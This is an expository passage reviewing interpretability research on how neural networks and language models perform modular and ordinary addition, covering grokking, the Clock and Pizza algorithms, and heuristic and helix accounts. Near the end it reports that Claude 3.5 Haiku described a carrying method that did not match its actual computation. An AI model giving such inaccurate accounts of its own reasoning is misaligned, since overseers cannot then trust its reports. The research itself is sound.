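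$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Each neuron therefore contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. In Yip and colleagues' main model, the rectangles came within 3–5% of the true integral at each of its four frequencies. They also derived upper bounds on the error from the weights alone, because checking it by running every possible input provides little insight. These bounds ranged from 48% to 70%, and they said they didn't fully understand why the actual error is so much smaller.

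Fixed attention leads to a variant of the algorithm in which the score also depends on $a-b$, so the result doesn't apply directly to the 2023 model. But it shows that a layer of ReLU neurons can perform the step that the earlier explanation assumed.

### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves, and a list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. The trained embedding had substantial strength at only six of them, and later parts of the model used five of those six. Attention weights and neuron activations also varied periodically with $a$ and $b$. The logits, as functions of $a$ and $b$, had only 20 sizeable wave components out of more than 12,000.

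They then examined how the model's output depends on its neurons. The algorithm uses a sine and a cosine at each of the five frequencies, so $W_L$, a 113 × 512 matrix that could have 113 important directions, should have only ten. An approximation of $W_L$ using only the ten predicted directions differed from $W_L$ by less than 0.55% of its size. When the researchers projected the neuron activations onto these directions, the predicted functions $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

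The third line of evidence concerns single neurons. If a neuron helps to multiply the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$, its activation should be a combination of those terms and products of two of them, all at one frequency. Combinations of this form explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. The neurons also fell into groups by frequency. For example, the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 affected the logits almost exclusively through the sine and cosine at that frequency.

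Finally, the researchers replaced or removed parts of the computation. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, so lower is better. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten predicted directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
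| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the ten predicted directions | 5.27 |

Some of these changes cut the loss by 70% or more, but the absolute improvement was tiny because the original model already gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998%. The direction of the change is more informative. Ablations normally make a model worse, as they did in the studies of facts and induction heads, but here the model improved slightly when the researchers deleted everything that wasn't part of their explanation. The ten directions were also necessary, since the model did worse than guessing without them (last row).

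The trigonometric algorithm is better supported than any explanation of a language model's behaviour so far, because the intervention tests cover all possible inputs, the formulas specify in advance what each part should compute, and the explanation is far shorter than a table of 12,769 sums.

Four more models with the same design but different random starting weights used the same method as the first model, each with its own three or four frequencies. The sum of cosines fit the logits less well under some other conditions. It explained only 63.9% of their variance in a model trained on 80% of the pairs, and as little as 71% in models trained with dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training.

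*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (Yildirim, 2026), a single-author preprint, revisited addition modulo 113 with several transformer designs. In the successful models, retaining only the five strongest frequencies kept accuracy above 99%. In the ordinary version with layer normalisation, those frequencies still accounted for the answers, but the predicted waves explained at most about 54% of the variance in the neuron activations, a much looser fit than in 2023.

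### Progress measures

Test accuracy suggests that nothing happens for thousands of epochs and that the model then suddenly learns to add. Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to look for progress in between. A progress measure, in their sense, is a quantity that changes more smoothly than accuracy, starts to change before the jump and has a causal connection to it. They defined two:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the algorithm improves, even if something else in the network is spoiling the answers.
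- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing and everything else remains. It stays low while the model relies on memorised answers, which should be spread over all frequencies, and rises as the model comes to depend on the algorithm.

Together the two measures divide the training of the main model into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
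|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses changed little, but the model gradually relied less on memorised answers and more on the trigonometric algorithm to solve the training pairs. Test accuracy remained low because the memorised part still added misleading scores to unfamiliar pairs. When the researchers removed everything except the key frequencies during this period, accuracy improved. The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore came when the model lost the memorised part, after the algorithm had formed.

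Weight decay may explain the switch. Each memorised pair adds to the size of the weights, while the algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many pairs there are. Once both can produce the right answers, training can shrink the weights by removing the memorised part. As this account predicts, the sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply during cleanup. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the models didn't grok and excluded loss didn't rise, which suggests the algorithm never formed.

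The amount of data matters for the same reason. Models trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked. With 60% or more, training and test loss fell together, and with 10% or 20%, the models had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. The account also fits results for other moduli. With $p=53$ there are fewer pairs to memorise, and the models grokked only after the researchers increased weight decay fivefold. With $p=401$, 30% of the pairs is over 48,000 examples, and the models generalised immediately.

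Limited data also distinguishes grokking from the sudden appearance of induction heads. Nanda and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model to continue repeated stretches of random tokens. When trained on new sequences at every step, the model formed induction heads abruptly, but training and test loss fell together. When trained repeatedly on the same 512 sequences, it memorised them first and grokked later.

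### A table first, then an algorithm

The progress measures suggest that the network first solves the task with something like a lookup table and later with an algorithm. If so, the right explanation of a network can depend on when in training someone examines it. Beckmann and Queloz point to evidence that a network's internal complexity typically decreases when it groks, as we would expect if a short algorithm replaces a long lookup table.

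However, the lookup table may not be a separate mechanism. He and colleagues tracked the waves in each neuron of their attention-free network as it grokked. At the end of memorisation, the network correctly added the training pairs and their mirror images, such as 5 + 3 after training on 3 + 5, but failed completely on other pairs. Yet its neurons already contained the waves the final solution would use, along with many others. They call this a "perturbed Fourier solution". Over the rest of training, the strongest wave in each neuron kept growing and weight decay removed the others.

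In this network, the table became the algorithm through a change in the proportions of its components. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of two competing circuits, one of which replaces the other. The transformer differs from this network in design, modulus and amount of training data, so it may have behaved differently. But low test accuracy alone doesn't show that a network stores separate memorised entries, as a table does.

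Memorisation is also avoidable. Yildirim changed the transformer so that every vector in the residual stream has length one, and limited the size of the logits. The model can then represent information only in a vector's direction, which suits points on a circle. Averaged over ten runs, the ordinary transformer generalised after 54,160 epochs and the modified one after 2,480, even without weight decay. The modified model's training and test accuracy rose together, and it learned the same kind of trigonometric solution. Fixing the attention weights so that the model averages the tokens also removed the delay.

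The first modification helps only when it suits the task. Yildirim tried it on combining permutations of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters. The ordinary transformer generalised in eight of ten runs. The modified one fitted its training data perfectly but never generalised.

### Why training finds sines and cosines

A network could add numbers in other ways, so this algorithm's success doesn't explain why training produces it. One way to explain this is to prove that the algorithm is the best solution by some standard. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial in place of the ReLU. Among weights of a fixed overall size, they looked for those that maximize the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. In a sufficiently wide network,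 every neuron in this optimal solution uses a single frequency, and every possible frequency occurs. For two inputs and $p=113$, their bound on the required width is 448 neurons.

The transformer from 2023 has 512 neurons but uses only five of the 56 frequencies. The theorem therefore explains why a neuron would specialise in one frequency, but it doesn't describe the transformer's full solution. The transformer also has attention and a different non-linearity, and the theorem uses an unusual measure of weight size.

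He and colleagues studied how the frequencies develop during training. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency. In a simplified version of the network, with squares instead of ReLUs and very small starting weights, they proved that the frequencies grow independently and that an initial lead increases over time. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron is usually the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output phases already fit together. This explains why models with different starting weights end up with different frequencies.

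*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (preprint, October 2026) argues that earlier theory does not fully explain why networks learn to use waves for modular addition. Researchers already knew that waves suit the task, so they wrote the weights as sums of waves and then showed that training favors them. The preprint tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

### Limits of the example

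The same objection applies to the discovery of the algorithm. The weights look simple only after a Fourier transform. The researchers knew to try one because they saw periodic patterns and knew the mathematics of modular addition. They also knew the trigonometric identities for sums of angles. If a network used a method that mathematicians hadn't described, its weights might look just as simple in other coordinates, but nobody would know which ones to try.

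Modular addition is also unusually well suited to explanation by algorithm. Each of the 12,769 inputs has a single correct answer, and the network performs only this task, so one circuit can account for nearly everything in it. A language model has many circuits that share the same weights, and it has too many possible inputs to list. It also learns arithmetic from text along with everything else, so it may not learn the same method.

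Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The measures also require a finished model, because the researchers used it to identify the key frequencies that they then measured at earlier stages of training. They could show that the algorithm had been forming for thousands of epochs before the jump, but they could not predict when the jump would come.

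## Whether different networks learn the same algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the trigonometric algorithm in four more models, but those differed from the first only in their random starting weights. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) also changed the design in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some used a second algorithm. They called the trigonometric algorithm the Clock and the second one the Pizza.

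### Averaging instead of multiplying

Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$. The Clock then adds the two angles, which requires products such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The Pizza averages the two points instead:

$$\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)\\ \sin(wa)+\sin(wb)\end{pmatrix} = \cos\!\big(\tfrac w2(a-b)\big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\big(\tfrac w2(a+b)\big)\\ \sin\big(\tfrac w2(a+b)\big)\end{pmatrix}.$$

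The average lies inside the circle, either at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. All pairs with the same answer therefore have averages on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. To find the slice, the network has to double the angle and treat opposite points alike. Absolute values do both, since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every $t$, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for a candidate $c$ is then approximately

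$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac w2(a-b)\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs.

In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, the average of the two points is $(-0.56, -0.27)$, at an angle of 205.7 degrees and a distance of 0.62 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after a full turn, the position of the right answer, 1. But the right answer's score falls from 1 to 0.62, and its lead over the next candidates falls from 0.38 to 0.23. The sum 2 + 6 has the same answer, but its two points lie almost opposite each other, so their average is only 0.22 from the centre and the lead falls to 0.08. Using several frequencies helps, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

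The fixed-attention model that Yip and colleagues explained works in this way.

### Measurements that tell them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention weights were constant. Both had circular embeddings and added correctly, so accuracy alone could not distinguish them.

| Measurement | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
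| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so both changes have the same effect. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. A value near zero means that the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, as the Pizza's extra factor implies.

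An intervention by Zhong and colleagues supported the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. When they kept only one circle of the embedding, the constant-attention model failed completely when the inputs differed by certain amounts, while the ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

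The second figure is high even though its formula is the wrong one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap in artificial data, where the Clock's waves explained 81% of the variance in a pure Pizza pattern. A good fit between cosines and logits is therefore weak evidence for the Clock unless someone has also tested the Pizza formula.

### How the architecture decides

To find out what makes a network learn one or the other, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention weights with constant ones in different proportions. Networks learned the Pizza when the proportion of ordinary attention was low and the Clock when it was higher, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the Clock. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight is still a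 single number. After several tries, they also found a Pizza in a very wide transformer with ordinary attention.

Some networks seem to use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others. The transformer from 2023 may be one of them, since its attention heads multiplied at only two of its five frequencies.

Most of the trained networks fit neither description. Among one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34.3% had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The other embeddings included lines and three-dimensional curves, which the study left unexplained. But the study counted an embedding as circular only if its first four principal components were almost pure waves. A network that added by rotation could fail this test because one component mixed two frequencies. The share of networks that use some other algorithm may therefore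 be smaller than the share without circular embeddings.

### A universal algorithm for modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the ordinary theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91. For example, 10 is the only such number with remainders of 3 and 10. A network could add modulo 91 by finding the sum's two remainders and combining them. A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split this way.

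The approximate version replaces remainders with waves. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so a neuron that takes it as input responds equally to 0, 6 and 12. With a modulus of 67, adding 6 moves the wave forward by 66/67 of a turn, so the values at 0, 6 and 12 are almost equal. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such nearly equivalent numbers an "approximate coset". Each neuron's output is evidence that the answer belongs to one such set, and the network adds up this evidence across several frequencies so that the right answer scores highest.

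It doesn't need many. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network sums $m$ equally weighted cosines at random frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n=113$, an even chance of a 10% lead requires at least four frequencies ($m > 3.9$). The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

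The experiments covered transformers and simpler feed-forward networks with one to four layers, and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ at the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy, though later transformer layers also needed waves in $a+b$. The number of frequencies grew logarithmically, as predicted. With a modulus of 66, networks used frequencies that produce exact groups more often than other frequencies, which suggests that the grouping is useful.

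The networks all use waves at a few frequencies and add up the evidence from them in the same way. This description leaves open how a network gets from waves in $a$ and $b$ to scores for $a+b$, and the Clock and the Pizza differ in that step. McCracken and colleagues compare this to one search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Their account therefore describes the difference more coarsely without removing it. It predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but only the Pizza formula predicts for which sums the correct answer will have the narrowest lead.

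Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn all $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

### Whether trained networks learn the Clock at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron receives $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi')$. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, all the neurons at one frequency depend on the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of the Pizza's average up to scale, and the possible inputs form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons depend on four numbers, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The Clock would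 need neurons that receive the circle point for $a+b$, which a sum of separate waves in $a$ and $b$ can't provide.

Across hundreds of networks trained on addition modulo 59, the phases were usually equal or close, whether attention was constant or trainable. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in one frequency's neurons, both in a Pizza network and in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added, formed a torus.

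This is good evidence that the two architectures often give their first-layer neurons the same kind of input. But the plotted example from the published Clock network covers only one frequency, and a hybrid network could use the Clock at another. The newly trained networks also had 1,024 neurons, twice as many as Zhong and colleagues' standard model, and wider networks are more likely to learn the Pizza. The outputs can also differ even when the first-layer shape is the same, since the published measurements of distance irrelevance still differ by a factor of five.

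A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, does seem to multiply before the non-linearity. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) gave such a model images of two letters and trained it to draw the letter for their sum, with A to W standing for the numbers 0 to 22. The attention weights and the vectors they scaled each contained waves that depended on only one of the two numbers, while the input to the feed-forward layer's non-linearity consisted mainly of products such as $\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$. This is the Clock's method, so the claim that the Clock doesn't arise naturally is too broad.

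Networks have used waves more consistently than they have used any one way of combining them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) hoped that restricting most weights to −1 and 1 would lead networks to learn a simpler, discrete method. The networks again used a few key frequencies, with more noise, and Li could not establish which algorithm they had learned.

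### Multiplication in different coordinates

Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to be an exception. Earlier researchers had found all frequencies in these networks' embeddings, instead of the few found for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that these researchers had looked at the numbers in the wrong order.

When the modulus is prime, every non-zero number is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, that number can be 3:

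| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave in the exponent | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and multiplying numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents are also 4 and 5, and they add up to 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with exponent 3 is 6, which matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The last row of the table is a simple cosine wave when the numbers are ordered by exponent, but it looks irregular in their usual order.

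Nguyen trained the 2023 transformer design on multiplication modulo 113, then applied a Fourier transform to the embedding twice, once with the numbers in their usual order and once in a new order. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate, was 0.07 in the usual order and 0.58 in the new one. Four frequencies stood out in the new order, compared with none in the usual order. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their strength at one frequency also rose, from 0 to 496 out of 512. The network appears to turn multiplication into addition and then add using waves.

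The evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, and doesn't include ablations like those that supported the algorithm for addition. The pattern appeared in about 80% of training runs at this modulus, so about a fifth remain unexplained. The comparison still shows that a network can look unreadable because researchers chose the wrong basis, the coordinates they use to describe it. A failed search for an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But Nguyen could use the mathematics of multiplication to decide which order to try, and most tasks that language models perform offer no such guide.

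### Disputed algorithms for other groups

Addition and multiplication are examples of a group, a set with a rule for combining its members. Shuffles of a list also form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. McCracken and colleagues describe a dispute over networks trained on shuffles. One team proposed that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, which generalises rotation on a circle. Another team examined networks trained under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the first item to third place.

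McCracken and colleagues side with the second team and conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear for every group. They acknowledge that they haven't tested the groups between addition modulo a prime, which has the least structure, and shuffles, which have the most.

### How many explanations fit one network

Several explanations may also fit a single network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) on networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

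They looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreted the neurons in them as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each step.

| Explanation | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Gives every right answer with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretation of a circuit as logic gates | Agrees with the activations of its neurons | 45,543, or 536 per circuit |
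| Match for one of two algorithms | Interventions on algorithm and network have the same effects | 159 |

The first two numbers are too high as measures of variety. XOR has only four input pairs, so the test is easy to pass, and adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The last row is more troubling because both algorithms perfectly matched the same network under interventions, which are a stricter test.

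As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept several explanations, as long as each predicts and controls behaviour, or require an explanation to account for the whole network, including parts it might otherwise leave out. It also helps to measure more than the answers, since the Clock and the Pizza give the same answers but differ in the size of their logits.

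### Different circuits in language models

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found a less worrying kind of variety in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used an automatic method to search for the circuit that continues a repeated sequence of either common or rare tokens, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits contained different connections, even when two searches used tokens of similar frequency. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

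Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that different circuits are not enough to show different mechanisms. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. This answers part of the worry about where an algorithm is located. It doesn't show that only one algorithm fits the shared core, and they did not examine token positions or features within a component.

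The result may not extend to other cases. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses questions in ordinary language to test every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

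## How language models do arithmetic

Researchers have given three explanations of how pretrained language models add ordinary numbers: a collection of stored patterns, rotation on circles, and two calculations that run side by side. The first two explanations come from studies of almost the same models.

### Neurons with numerical keys

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late feed-forward layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

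They then interpreted single neurons as key-value pairs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many keys responded to a numerical pattern, such as an even first number or a result within a certain range. One neuron in layer 24 fired when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and its value raised the logits of those numbers. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers in the problem often wrote information for later layers instead of raising the logits of answers.

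A model answers 226 − 68 by combining neurons, none of which identifies 158 on its own. Suppose one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, a second those from 140 to 165, and a third all numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call a collection of such rules a "bag of heuristics".

This differs from memorising individual answers. About 26,000 subtractions with numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, and the neuron in layer 24 covers them with one rule. Nikankin and colleagues therefore concluded that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

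An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. A neuron qualified if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic should cover. The researchers had defined the types after looking at activation patterns, so the 91% shows that the patterns are recognisable but not that the model depends on them.

Two ablation experiments tested that dependence. In the first, removing all neurons belonging to one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and usually had less effect on other prompts. In the second, the researchers used the numbers in each prompt to predict which neurons the model's answer should depend on. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B,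 removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, even early in training.

The account explains errors less well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, and the neurons for the wrongly answered prompts gave the right answer only slightly less support in total.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly. Instead of starting with neurons, the study asked how the models represent a number. After the first layer of GPT-J, the vectors for successive numbers varied in waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also changed steadily along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modelled the vector for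 $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\big)^\top \quad\text{with } T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

where the list contains one sine and one cosine for each period, nine entries in all, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix.

To add 36 and 59, the model would add their positions on each circle:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Result | What it says about the sum |
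|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | Last two digits are 95 |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | Overall size |

As in modular addition, several circles work better than one. On the period-100 circle, 94 and 96 lie only 3.6 degrees from 95, but they are farther from it on the circles with shorter periods. The line is also necessary, because 95 and 195 have the same position on all four circles.

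Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran a prompt with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with a fitted version of the correct number's vector, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The table shows the best layer for each kind of fit in GPT-J.

| Vector patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| Actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
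| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect, more than the nine principal components did, although those capture the most variance that any nine directions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. But the principal components did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the vectors probably contain other numerical information too.

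In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn this into an answer. The researchers kept 1% of the neurons and replaced the inputs to their non-linearities with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. With these replacements, the neurons gave about 75% of the accuracy they had with their actual inputs.

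Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the most important step, the calculation that combines two numbers, though they suspect that the network uses the angle-addition identities. Their evidence shows that the network turns the numbers' helices into a helix for the sum, but not how. They call the whole method "Clock", which goes beyond this evidence, because the Pizza algorithm also turns circles for $a$ and $b$ into a circle for $a+b$. The sum's helix had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, possibly because Llama's feed-forward layers are gated.

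### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used trained features to study the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they use an attribution graph to trace how the model gets from one prompt to its answer. They first replace the feed-forward layers with a transcoder that has 30 million features. The graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its connections show how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. The researchers remove weak connections and group similar features by hand.

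A graph describes the replacement model more directly than it describes the original. It has extra nodes for what the transcoder doesn't reproduce, and it copies the attention patterns from the original without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore check the graphs by changing features in the original model. They report that the graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

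In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine, so the model doesn't need to carry a 1. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95.

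The feature for 6 and 9 acts like an entry in an addition table. An ungated neuron can't skip this step and detect every pair of digits whose sum ends in 5. Suppose its input is a term for the first digit plus a term for the second, $u(a)+v(b)$. Then

$$[u(6)+v(9)]+[u(7)+v(8)] = [u(6)+v(8)]+[u(7)+v(9)].$$

If the neuron fires above zero for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, at least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the neuron also fires for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums don't end in 5. Separate detectors for particular pairs avoid the problem, and a later layer can combine their outputs.

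The 6-and-9 feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. For example, it is active when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers count up from 1959, so volume 36 belongs to 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence for the last-digit path, because the intervention changed the answer in a specific, predicted way.

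When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Yet the graph for 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carrying step elsewhere in the model, but the explanation is clearly not a reliable report of the calculation.

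### A last-digit rule as a sum of waves

The three accounts overlap more than their names suggest. A rule that responds to numbers ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers, so it can be written exactly as a sum of waves:

$$\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{10}(n-5)\Big) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \text{ ends in } 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Apart from a constant, the sum contains waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. Of these, the helix includes only 10, 5 and 2. With those three waves and the constant, a number ending in 5 scores 0.60, numbers ending in 4 or 6 score 0.22, and all others score 0.10 or less. The three waves are therefore enough to pick the right last digit. A neuron that applies the rule, a trained feature for "ends in 5" and a position on the period-10 circle may all describe the same calculation.

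Rules that detect a range of values fit the helix less well. Its linear component and its wave with a period of 100 can represent approximate size, but a rule that switches on sharply at 150 and off at 180 needs many short waves that the helix lacks. Neurons that implement such rules could account for part of the performance that the fitted waves in GPT-J did not reproduce.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

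*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) directly connects neurons with waves in Llama 3.1 8B, for which the evidence for the helix had been weaker. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 into February. Networks trained on modular addition rotate around a circle, but Llama doesn't use this method here, even though it represents the months on a circle.

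To show this, Feucht and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carried the result. The two inputs came together in feed-forward layer 18 at the last position. When the researchers patched the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching in the opposite direction made an addition prompt produce the sum, 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because dates and times never need them. The helix helps explain this error, since 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100.

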